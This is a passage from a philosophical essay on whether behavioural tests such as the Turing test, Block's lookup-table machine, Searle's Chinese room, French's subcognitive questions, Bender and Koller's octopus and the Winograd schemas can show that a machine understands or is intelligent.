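Defenders of behavioural tests answer that people recognised minds long before they knew any neuroscience. Harnad says that brain scanning plays no part in how we judge one another from day to day. This shows that people can have justified beliefs about other minds without knowing about the brain. The objection remains, though, because people who knew nothing about neurons still knew that their neighbours had been born, grown up and had bodies like their own.

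A better reply is that behaviour could make up for a lack of shared biology. Imagine visitors from another planet who learn our languages, mend our engines and argue with us about the terms of trade. They share neither our anatomy nor our ancestry, yet it would be strange to suspect that they understood nothing. If their behaviour is enough to show understanding, then shared biology isn't necessary and only reduces the amount of behavioural evidence needed.

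Unlike the visitors, language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which could explain why they write as people do. A model that describes grief movingly may have learned how people describe it. Defenders of behavioural tests therefore need tasks on which copying human text would lead to the wrong answer. The lack of a human body or childhood is a reason to ask for more behavioural evidence, but it doesn't show that no amount would be enough.

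Konigsberg thinks behaviour must be combined with theories about internal processes, and he gives an example from psychology. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both depicted the same three-dimensional object at different angles. People took about one second longer for every extra 60 degrees of rotation. This steady increase, which a record of right and wrong answers would not have shown, suggested that they were turning one of the objects in their minds.

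The experiment supports Konigsberg's view that scores alone are not enough evidence. But response times are also behaviour, so a behavioural test revealed something about the process. The counting machine's response times would likewise show that it counts if its answers didn't all come after the same delay, because adding 38 would take it longer than adding 2.

### Have machines passed?

Turing predicted that in about 50 years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. People often treat this forecast as the test's pass mark, so that a program passes if it fools at least 30% of judges. In 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges in a competition, and reports followed that it had passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the trial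 was too small to show how the program would do against average interrogators. It also points out that the 70% and the five minutes are parts of Turing's forecast, not requirements of his test, which can be longer or stricter.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a more careful trial for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then decided which partner was human. A judge guessing at random would choose the program half the time.

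The result depended heavily on the models' instructions. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges chose it as the human in 73% of games. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56%. Without the character, GPT-4.5 reached 36% and LLaMa 38%. The researchers also tested two weaker programs for comparison. Judges chose ELIZA in 23% of its games and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model given no character to play, in 21%.

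The judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they had seen no difference between it and people, they would have chosen each about half the time, so they noticed some difference and took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

It is also hard to treat these scores as a measure of understanding. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can answer many questions that ELIZA can't. Playing a character doubled GPT-4.5's score without giving it any new ability to reason. Both results make sense if the test measures how human a program seems, which is how Jones and Bergen describe it.

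GPT-4.5 met the standard in Turing's forecast, and would have met it even without a character to play. But it did not face the tests that the strongest defences of behavioural evidence describe. Dennett had in mind determined questioners who could ask anything, and five minutes split between two conversations leaves little time for such questioning. Harnad wrote that fooling 70% of people once is scientifically meaningless, because a real pen pal can keep up a correspondence for life.

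### From performance to general intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued from the range and quality of what current AI systems can do that they already have general intelligence. They denied that general intelligence requires perfection or similarity to human beings. Judging systems by what they can do avoids one weakness of the Turing test, since a system can solve a hard problem without seeming human.

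Konigsberg objects to this inference. He complains that AI researchers credit a system with reasoning or understanding because its answers are correct, without investigating how it produced them. One of his examples is a 2023 paper in which researchers attributed general intelligence to GPT-4 because it performed well on many tasks, while declining to claim that it genuinely understood. He thinks better benchmarks can't solve the problem if they still record only outputs.

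Which side is right depends partly on whether "general intelligence" means reliable success or success through the right kind of process. If it means reliable success, critics should look for tasks on which the systems fail. If the process matters, Chen and colleagues also need evidence against rival explanations, and testing the systems on new problems can provide some of that evidence. Konigsberg would have to say which process intelligence requires, and why a system that solved new problems in every field by another process would not count as intelligent.

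## The view that the same behaviour can hide a missing capability

Someone can hold that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers without knowing which process intelligence requires. They only need to describe one process that clearly isn't enough for intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block tried to do this by imagining a machine that converses sensibly on any subject by looking up every reply.

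Block uses "psychologism" for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically to anything anyone might say to them, even if one were fully intelligent and the other not at all. By "intelligent" he means able to think or reason, not cleverer than others.

### The definition that Block attacks

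Block wanted to refute the best behavioural definition of intelligence he could find, so he started with the definition of intelligence as passing the Turing test and improved it. That definition relies on judges, who may mistake a simple program like ELIZA for an intelligent one or reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like. Block therefore replaced the judges with a requirement that replies be "sensible". He doubted that anyone could define "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence, but he granted for the sake of argument that his opponents could.

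He also changed the definition from what a system tends to do to what it has the capacity to do. An intelligent person who is paralysed or pretends to be stupid doesn't tend to answer sensibly but still has the capacity to. The final definition equates conversational intelligence with the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

This version avoids a standard objection to behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is just a matter of behaving, or tending to behave, in certain ways. The objection is that a perfect actor could show every sign of pain without feeling any. It is much harder to imagine someone without intelligence faking it perfectly, because the pretence would seem to take intelligence. Block designed his machine to fake intelligence perfectly without having any.

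### How the table works

People can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. In some of them, everything one party says is sensible. Block imagines a large and clever team writing down all of these sensible conversations. The team gives that party a single personality, such as that of Block's Aunt Bertha, to make the replies convincing.

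When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way for the hour. In another version, the team arranges the conversations as a tree, with a branch for everything the judge might say and one stored reply to each.

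The table machine for sums is a smaller version of Block's machine. Because each entry in Block's machine covers the whole conversation so far, the machine can also refer back to earlier remarks. If a man says that he isn't married and later mentions his wife, the team has prepared a suitable reply for that sequence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the team could even store a delay for each reply. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and the machine could wait as long as she would.

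Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it answers a remark with a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun in advance for that conversation. But he thinks a machine would have intelligence of its own if its engineers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems.

Block compares his machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that somebody else thought of. But the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, while the programmers who wrote the machine's table of replies never hear the judge. Block concludes that the machine, unlike the radio, has the capacity to respond sensibly. It therefore satisfies the definition of intelligence, and the definition must be wrong if the machine isn't intelligent.

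Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort", not because its replies come from other people. In a footnote, he argues that an identical machine that came into existence by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, even though nobody would have thought of its puns.

### What Block's argument asks of a mechanism

Block claims only that at least one kind of process rules out intelligence. He doesn't require a machine to think as people do. If psychologists discovered that articulate Martians' minds worked on quite different principles from ours, he says, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians were not intelligent after all.

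He admits he can say little about what his machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of information processing that may involve applying general principles. He thinks a counterexample doesn't need such an account. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. That is a fair defence of his use of the table, but it helps little with a system whose processing is more complex than a lookup but not known to be rich enough.

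Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had stated the basic idea in 1956, in a passage that Shieber quotes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). They wrote that a machine with "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses" to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not our usual idea of it. According to McDermott, they thought a definition of thinking should take into account how a machine arrives at its responses. Block added the detailed construction and replied to likely objections.

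*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour counts against it, not its internal processing. This argument works only if the machine behaves differently in some way from an intelligent speaker. A judge could find no difference within the hour, because the team has prepared a sensible response to everything. After the hour the machine has nothing left to say, but Block answers that people also have limits. Few could keep up a conversation for 90 years, and a team could in principle prepare a table for any fixed length of time.

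### Why nobody could build the table

Block estimated the table's size. He took the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words and assumed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark. If the judge types half of the sentences, the tree has about (10^15)^50 = 10^750 branches, still far too many to store.

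A different calculation replaces Block's guess with a measurement. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per character, so that on average each new character is about as hard to predict as the toss of a coin. That gives roughly 2^*n* sensible texts of *n* characters. Shieber compares this number with the amount of information that the observable universe could store. Physicists have derived a limit of about 10^120 bits from the holographic principle, which ties the information in a region to its surface area. The number of texts passes that limit when

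2^*n* > 10^120, or *n* > 120 × log₂10 ≈ 399

About 400 characters of English, or 80 words, are therefore enough. For his main calculation, Shieber uses a higher limit of 10^200 bits and gets about 670 characters, which take less than a minute to say. Even a limit of 10^1200 bits gives only about 4,000 characters.

These figures count everything both speakers say, but only the judge's remarks create new branches in the tree, so the 400 characters must all come from the judge. If the machine says as much as the judge, the conversation is twice as long but still takes less than a minute at Shieber's rate of 200 words a minute.

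The machine also needs a reply when a judge types something that makes little sense. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters per turn, mostly using the 10,000 most common words in any order. He counts about 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn. For a 50-turn interview he gives a total of about 10^17,500, although his figures multiply out to 10^18,350.

Arithmetic leads to the same result without any estimate of how English works. Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* replaces conversation with a simpler task, adding up a list of numbers. Twenty ten-digit numbers contain 200 digits, so there are 10^200 possible lists, and a lookup table would need an entry for each one. A child who has learned to carry can do any of these sums by hand.

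Block had two answers to the problem of size. He suggested that if matter were infinitely divisible, the table might fit inside something as small as a human head. Shieber replied that the holographic limit holds however finely matter divides. Block also pointed out that people misread questions, lose interest and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as they do might need only a few small trees and some of ELIZA's tricks.

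McDermott objects that nobody has shown how such tricks could shrink the table enough. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." A complete tree needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might have given. A programmer can save an enormous amount of space by having the machine store the name and insert it later, but the machine is then keeping information and using it when needed. With enough such tricks, the machine becomes an ordinary program that works out many of its replies, and Block's argument no longer shows that it lacks intelligence.

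### From one conversation to the others

A machine could pass a particular test without the complete table. A recording of the one conversation that happens to take place would be enough, and it would fit on a single page. So the size of the table matters only if passing a test is evidence about the conversations that didn't take place.

Shieber bases this step on interactive proofs, a method from computer science in which an examiner becomes convinced of a claim by asking unpredictable questions. For example, a man might claim that two complicated diagrams of dots joined by lines have different patterns of connections. The examiner secretly picks one, redraws it with the dots in new positions and asks him which diagram it came from. He can work out the answer if the patterns differ, but can only guess if they are the same. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20,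 or about one in a million.

Shieber treats a series of Turing tests in the same way. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible sequences of remarks, and an examiner picks *k* sequences at random. The chance that the machine does well on more than three-quarters of them is less than e^(−*k*/16). That limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that keeps passing therefore almost certainly has a general capacity. To get that capacity from memory alone, it would need stored replies to at least half of all possible sequences, which would still take an impossibly large table.

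Both steps are necessary because the limit on storage rules out a machine that has memorised replies to most conversations, while the random questions rule out one that has memorised only the conversations in the test. Shieber claims only that Block's table gives no reason to doubt that whatever passes is intelligent, not that he has proved it.

In practice, examiners ask about the weather, set well-known puzzles and repeat each other's questions. A builder who can predict these questions needs to prepare far fewer replies than if they were picked at random from everything that anyone could type. Shieber's calculation therefore supports tests with unpredictable questions, but gives little support to tests that use a fixed list that has been in circulation for years. Shieber points out that it also doesn't help someone who only reads a transcript, because the reader can't tell whether the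 examiner kept to questions that the machine was known to handle well.

Small programs can also pass a Turing test by relaying another person's replies. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Shieber turns this into a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at the same time and passes each judge's remarks to the other. Each judge has an intelligent conversation, and the program needs almost no storage. To rule this out, the examiner has to know that the machine isn't in contact with anyone else, which is a fact about the test's setup rather than the replies.

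### What the table refutes

Block's argument against the definition requires only that the machine be logically possible, so it doesn't matter if the table is too large to build.

One way to save the definition is to add that the system must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had considered a similar amendment and replied that anyone who made it had accepted his main point, because a limit on storage is a condition on what happens inside the machine. Shieber agrees that the limit is an internal condition, but he argues that, given what physicists know about the universe, a behavioural test can show that a real machine meets it.

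Passing the test is also still evidence of intelligence, because the machine Block describes can't exist and so can't be what passed. Real false passes have causes such as shortcuts and memorised questions, and Block's argument doesn't show how common these are.

### Could a table be intelligent after all?

McDermott doesn't think readers are entitled to accept Block's verdict on his machine, as most do. He first asks where the table would come from. If actors improvise Aunt Bertha's replies during the test, the judge is talking to the actors. With enough actors, they could record a reply to each thing the judge might say in the next turn. With more, they could stay two turns ahead, and so on until they have recorded every reply before the test begins. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors. If he is right, Block's machine is much more like the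 radio than Block allowed, and it shouldn't count as taking the test at all.

McDermott then describes a table that can be made without actors. He supposes that scientists one day write a program that thinks as Aunt Bertha does, leaving aside whether it is conscious. In an hour, the program can receive only a limited number of inputs and enter a limited number of states. Another program could in principle work through them all and record the results in a table. McDermott regards this table as an "optimized" version of the original, equally intelligent but able to run for only an hour. In his view, anyone who accepts that the original thinks can't dismiss the possibility that the table does too.

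The adding machines illustrate where McDermott and Block disagree. An engineer could run the carrying machine on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and copy its answers into the table machine. If adding means working out a sum when asked, the table machine still doesn't add, because all the carrying happened earlier. McDermott would say that we should consider the whole table, including how it preserves the first machine's work, and not just the trivial act of finding a row.

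His argument shows that Block needs an extra premise, not that a table can think. The premise is that thinking has to happen during the conversation. Many people will find it plausible, but Block's description of the machine doesn't prove it.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's objection to behavioural tests covers much more than lookup tables. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to claims about AI researcher Roger Schank's programs, which took in a short story and answered questions about it much as a person would. Some people concluded that the machine literally understood the story. Searle called this position "strong AI", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind.

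Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the shapes of the symbols with other shapes, and passes back the result. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes him as saying that "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have". If running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either.

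The story rests on Searle's general claim that handling symbols according to their form (syntax), as a program does, is never enough to produce the meaning (semantics) that thoughts have.

The systems reply is that Searle should have looked for understanding in the whole system, which includes the man, the rule book, the boxes of symbols and the notes he makes as he works. Nobody expects a single part of the brain to understand Chinese on its own, so the man's failure to understand it doesn't show that the whole system fails to. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

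This answer assumes that if the system inside the man understood Chinese, the man would know it. The systems reply's defenders deny this. They can say that the memorised rules would produce understanding he couldn't report in English, because nothing connects it to the English sentences he uses to describe himself. They then have to accept that one head can contain two separate sets of thoughts, which many people find hard to believe.

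Levesque argues against Searle's answer with the adding task. In it, a man who can't add memorises a book of instructions that lets him produce the right total for any list of twenty ten-digit numbers. A lookup table would need 10^200 entries, so any book short enough to memorise has to contain a general procedure that works on the numbers themselves. A man who has mastered it has learned to add, whatever he thinks he is doing. Levesque concludes that even this behaviour, which is much simpler than speaking Chinese, requires the right mental abilities.

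He is right that the man can now add, in the sense that he gets sums right by a general method, but this may not refute Searle. A person can learn to carry digits without knowing that they stand for quantities, and could then add up a shopping bill without realising that the total had anything to do with money. Searle's complaint is about meaning, so he could agree that the man can add and still deny that the man knows what the numbers stand for.

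### What inspection could settle for Block and for Searle

Suppose that engineers open a machine that has passed a long and unpredictable conversation test, and find a program that stores what it hears, draws conclusions from it and applies general methods to new problems. This would remove Block's reason for denying that the machine was intelligent, since it doesn't use a lookup table. It wouldn't answer Searle's objection, because a man could follow this program, or a better one, by hand.

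On Block's view, looking inside a machine could settle whether it was intelligent, at least in clear cases. But reading the program wouldn't settle whether it understands for Searle, because his argument applies to any program. He believes that brains cause minds, so he would want to know whether the machine's physical parts produce understanding as a brain does. Nobody can check that without first knowing which features of a brain produce understanding.

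Block distinguishes his position from Searle's in a footnote, where he says that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, depending on whether the causes and effects among their internal states match those among ours. He comes closer to Searle near the end of the paper, where he describes a robot that contains a complete description of your psychology. When asked for its favourite philosopher, the robot calculates that you would say "Heraclitus" and gives that answer. Block says the robot arguably isn't thinking, although it uses no lookup table. Shieber found this hard to tell apart from Searle's view, and reports that Block told him in 2002 that the passage went too far.

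### Behaviourism in psychology and AI

Konigsberg, who wants AI evaluation to include evidence about internal processes, uses Block's table in a historical argument. Influenced by John Watson's 1913 manifesto, many academic psychologists accepted only observable behaviour as scientific evidence for nearly half a century and treated beliefs, reasoning and other internal processes as outside their subject. The "cognitive revolution" of the late 1950s made these processes a respectable topic again. Konigsberg argues that AI researchers are still in their own behaviourist period, inherited from Turing, who replaced a question about thinking with a test of behaviour.

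He wants researchers to keep using behavioural tests, just as psychologists kept observing behaviour, but to stop treating correct answers as enough to show reasoning. They do this when they report that a language model has shown medical reasoning because it passed a medical licensing exam.

The comparison fits that kind of report well, but it fits the field as a whole less well. Watson and his followers excluded internal processes on principle, whereas many AI researchers study them and have found networks that use different methods for the same task. Psychologists in the 1950s also could not record everything that happened in a person's brain. The developers of a language model can record every number it computes, so their difficulty is working out what the numbers mean.

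Psychologists also learned much about internal processes from behaviour. Edward Tolman, one of the dissenters Konigsberg mentions, argued in 1948 that rats form "cognitive maps" of their surroundings, based on how they ran through mazes. Konigsberg's own example of mental rotation relies on response times. In the late 1950s, the main change was that psychologists allowed themselves to explain behaviour by internal processes, and then designed experiments in which different processes would lead to different behaviour. AI researchers can do the same, which counts against Konigsberg's claim that better benchmarks can't answer questions about process.

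Konigsberg also overstates what Block's lookup table shows. He writes that a system that reasons and one that has memorised a lookup table can give identical outputs, and that no behavioural test could tell them apart. This is true of imaginary machines with unlimited storage. A real machine's storage is limited, so an examiner who gives it a few sums, each of twenty random ten-digit numbers, can be practically certain that it isn't looking up the totals in a table.

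## The view that a demanding enough test will expose the lack

Ned Block's lookup table answers everything sensibly and, in his view, has no intelligence at all. Other critics of AI doubt that a real system could do this. They expect anything that lacks understanding to give itself away, if not on today's tests then on a more demanding one. With *T* for tests and *S* for systems without understanding, their claim is:

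∀*S* ∃*T* (*S* fails *T*)

This contradicts the claim that some system without understanding would pass every test, which a critic needs in order to dismiss behavioural tests altogether.

### French's questions about hidden associations

The psychologist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that a typed conversation can reveal whether a machine has lived a human life. Over the years, people build up a vast network of unconscious associations from what they see, hear, smell and do. French called a question "subcognitive" if the answer depends on that network. In many of his examples, the respondent rates something from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), such as "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star, dry leaves as hiding places, or banana splits as medicine.

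French made up the word "Flugly", so nobody can look it up. He expected most people to find it cute as a name for a teddy bear, since it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly", but wrong for a film star. He anticipated the objection that such questions are unfair and should be banned, and replied that no clear line separates them from ordinary ones, since people rate names, jokes and advertisements all the time.

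French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, added questions about the body. In one, the judge asks whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like cold water on your head, a slap on the backside, a foot waking up after being asleep, or a mouthful of cold soup. Everyone French asked chose the foot. In another, the judge tells the candidate to press both palms together, fold down the two middle fingers and try to part the other fingertips, one pair at a time. The ring fingers won't separate. A person discovers this by trying, but a machine without hands would need a detailed theory of human hand muscles.

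French's examiner first puts a long list of subcognitive questions to a sample of people. She then asks both candidates the same questions and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's. A longer list makes her choice more reliable. Suppose that a person gives the most popular answer to 80% of the questions and a machine to 75%, with each answer independent of the others. If she settles ties by coin toss, she picks the person in only about 65% of trials with 20 questions, but in more than 99% with 1,000.

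A test this sensitive would also reject many people. French imagines a man who is like everyone else except that he was born with eyes on his knees. His answers to questions about long trousers and falling off bicycles would give him away. Intelligent people from other cultures would fail too, and French concludes that failing doesn't show a lack of intelligence. In his earlier paper, he compares the Turing test to a test of flight on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there agree to certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats would fail this test even though they can fly.

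French still thought that any machine that passed would be intelligent. But his argument supports the claim that a non-human history always shows in behaviour. To extend that claim to a lack of understanding, someone would have to explain why the capability being tested requires a human history. Such a requirement is plausible for knowing how cola feels in the mouth, but much less so for proving theorems.

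Even the claim about history may be too strong, because people write about their experiences. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), the computer scientist Peter Turney answered some of French's questions with a search engine. To rate "Flugly", he took web pages about glamorous actresses, accountants in movies and teddy bears, and found the share of each group that had a word beginning with "Flu" within ten words of "actress", "accountant" or "bear". He rated the lowest share 1 and the highest 10, and scaled the third proportionally between them.

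| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | All pages on the subject | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film star | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
| An accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| A teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |

French had put the three in the same order, although he thought "Flugly" a good name for the accountant. The demonstration is small, with the film star's rating resting on a single page, and Turney himself turned each question into a search. But it does show that text carries traces of experiences that the reader has never had. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, so French's examiner may need a longer list of questions today. The five-minute conversations in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a person didn't test French's claim, because his method needs many questions and a poll taken in advance.

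### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a claim about understanding itself. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) They call anything observable in language "form", including marks on a page and movements of the mouth. A "communicative intent" is what somebody uses language to achieve, such as getting a window opened. Meaning is the relation between the two. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents, then

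*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Meaning *M* is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent it can evoke. Understanding an expression is working out *i* from *e*, which takes knowledge of the situation as well as the words. In an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, someone advises against inviting "two China trips" to the same party, and the listener has to realise that the phrase refers to two people who have recently been to China.

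A language model that learns only from text is given expressions but no intents. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how expressions relate to intents, however much text it is given.

To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B.

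The octopus can manage small talk, because its replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it has noticed that B often answered similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply, as ELIZA's users did. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer would have to connect the words with real sticks and a real bear.

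John Searle supposed that the man in the Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker. Bender and Koller argue that a system which has learned only from form could not do this and "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They think memorising replies wouldn't be enough, because people keep thinking of new things to say, and the octopus in their thought experiment would need to store infinitely many replies.

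A second example doesn't require creative advice. Someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without showing it what happens when the programs run, and then asks it for a program's output. Bender and Koller admit that this seems "patently unfair", and say that this is their point. A system that had learned the meaning of Java could run the program, but the training data doesn't contain what the model would need to learn it. They say the same about a model that has seen English text and a separate collection of unlabelled photos, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

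The argument therefore starts from non-behavioural evidence, which A can't use because she doesn't know who is answering her or how they learned English. Bender and Koller first infer from the octopus's training that it lacks meaning, then predict that it will fail. If a system trained only on form kept passing increasingly sensitive tests, that would be a reason to doubt their premise about training.

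### Replies to the octopus

Good advice about catapults and bears takes experience as well as language. Plenty of fluent English speakers have never built a catapult or met a bear, and their advice might be no better than the octopus's, but nobody would conclude that they don't understand English. Bender and Koller could answer that these people would at least recognise a rope, while the octopus couldn't pick one out from a row of objects. Picking out a rope is a better test of whether the octopus knows what "rope" refers to, but A can't give that test by telegraph.

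The Java example has a different weakness. Programmers often store tests with their code, and these tests record what a program should return for a given input. Julian Michael points out in *To Dissect an Octopus* that a model completing a line that begins "assertEquals(f(x)," mostly has to work out the value of f(x). If f doubles a number, for example, the line might read "assertEquals(f(21), 42)". A model that can fill in the correct value for functions that were not in its training data has learned something about what happens when code runs. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from such tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Michael doubts that developers would need to add much, because the pattern is easy to spot and predicting it is part of predicting the next word.

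Michael also asks how much of a word's meaning is missing from text. Suppose the octopus has learned from the cable where every colour word lies between light and dark, warm and cool, and saturated and washed out, but doesn't know what any of these colours or qualities look like. Then it comes ashore, and A shows it examples of light, dark, warm and the rest. It can now use "lavender" correctly, although it has never heard the word while looking at anything lavender. Michael thinks it learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. If so, text can supply much of a word's meaning, and a little contact with the world may supply the rest.

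Bender and Koller also tried some examples on GPT-2. In five continuations of "Three plus five equals", it gave a wrong number four times (seven, six, ten and five) and no number once. One of its suggestions about the bear was to punch it with a stick and run to the store. Michael objects that GPT-2 had learned to continue web text, not to give true answers, so these failures may not show what it could do.

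According to Michael, the blogger Gwern Branwen found that GPT-3, the next model in the series, got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about bears. Michael suspects that this advice came partly from published advice on wildlife, and stresses that Bender and Koller meant the bear as an illustration, not a diagnostic test. Passing any number of tests can't refute their general claim that such a system will fail some test. But they had also argued that "three plus five" was beyond any pure language model, and GPT-3's correct sums are evidence against this.

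In 2026, ordinary chatbots can handle the published examples, including questions about photos and the output of short programs. Their success doesn't settle the argument about learning from text alone, because developers now also train them on images, people's ratings of their replies and the results of running code. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data about the world.

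Researchers still disagree about whether language models have semantics. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, finds five positions in the literature and places Bender and Koller among those who say the models have none at all. Others say the models have "inferential" semantics but not "referential" semantics. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, such as the fact that buying a car implies buying a vehicle, while referential semantics ties words to things in the world.

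Søgaard argues that language models have both. They are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they must have learned general ways of predicting it. The relations among words inside a model also resemble those in models of other languages and in models of images. The resemblance is close enough that researchers can match words between two languages without starting from a dictionary. Søgaard calls this "weak" referential semantics, because it links words to other representations of the world and not to the world itself. Much of this evidence comes from inside the models, so it doesn't depend on finding a question they can't answer. Bender and Koller could still say that resembling other representations doesn't give a model anyone's communicative intent.

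### The Winograd schemas

In 2012, the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a more objective alternative to the Turing test. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* covers its history. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, which can change what a pronoun refers to. In "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full", "it" is the cup. If "full" becomes "empty", "it" is the bottle. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose sentence about a committee and a parade permit works the same way. The answers are right or wrong, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's impressions. The designers also tried to make the questions "Google-proof", so that a web search or something similar wouldn't give the answers.

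The winning program at a 2016 competition got 58% right, when guessing would have got about 50%. GPT-3 reached nearly 90% in 2020, and by late 2021 the best models had reached about 97% on one widely used set, roughly the same as people.

Some of the schemas turned out to contain shortcuts. In "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster", a model can choose the sports car because "sports car" and "fast" often occur together in text. If "faster" becomes "slower", it can choose the mail truck for a similar reason. It can get both right without using the fact that a vehicle must be going faster than the one it passes.

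Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to repair the test in 2019 with WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 sentences written by paid online workers. They ran a fairly simple AI method on every sentence and discarded those it solved too easily. People scored about 94% on the rest, while models that had matched people on the original schemas scored much lower. Within about two years, however, larger models trained on thousands of WinoGrande sentences scored close to 90%.

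Quanta Magazine gives reasons to distrust this score too. The filter may have missed shortcuts that a larger model could find, and it sometimes removed one sentence of a pair and left the other. This matters because complete pairs guard against systems that ignore the changed word. A system that always chooses the cup gets one sentence of the water pair right and the other wrong. Over many complete pairs, a system that ignores the changed word scores 50% on single sentences, but 0% if it must get both sentences of a pair right. When a later study kept only complete pairs and required both answers to be correct, the models did much worse than people.

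### When is it fair to change a test after a pass?

In 2015, Morgenstern remarked that a pass by a statistical program would discredit the Winograd challenge. This held up well as a prediction, since models passed and researchers found shortcuts. But if we treat it as a rule, the test could never show that a statistical program has common sense, because any pass by such a program would discredit the test.

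A critic has good reason to change a test after a pass if they can identify a shortcut and show that it explains the score. In the sports car example, they could change the sentence to "The mail truck passed the sports car because it was going faster", so that the link between sports cars and speed suggests the wrong answer. If models that did well on the old sentences fail many like this one, and people don't, the old score was probably a false pass. If the models do well on these too, this shortcut doesn't explain their success, and the critic should look for another or give the models some credit.

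The study of complete pairs was a fair revision in this sense, because it checked a specific weakness and the models' scores fell. But Quanta Magazine also gives a more general reason for doubt, that understanding language requires understanding the world and a machine exposed only to language can't gain that understanding. This claim is close to Bender and Koller's premise about training data. If it is true, no score on Winograd schemas, even repaired ones, could show that such a machine understands. Evidence for the claim has to come from somewhere other than the test.

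Some programs learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without seeing any translations. Bender and Koller write that if these programs became as accurate as ones that learn from translated examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest a different lesson, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They deserve credit for saying so beforehand. But if success at translation wouldn't count against their view, failure can't count in its favour, by the same rule of probability that applies to critics who dismiss every pass.

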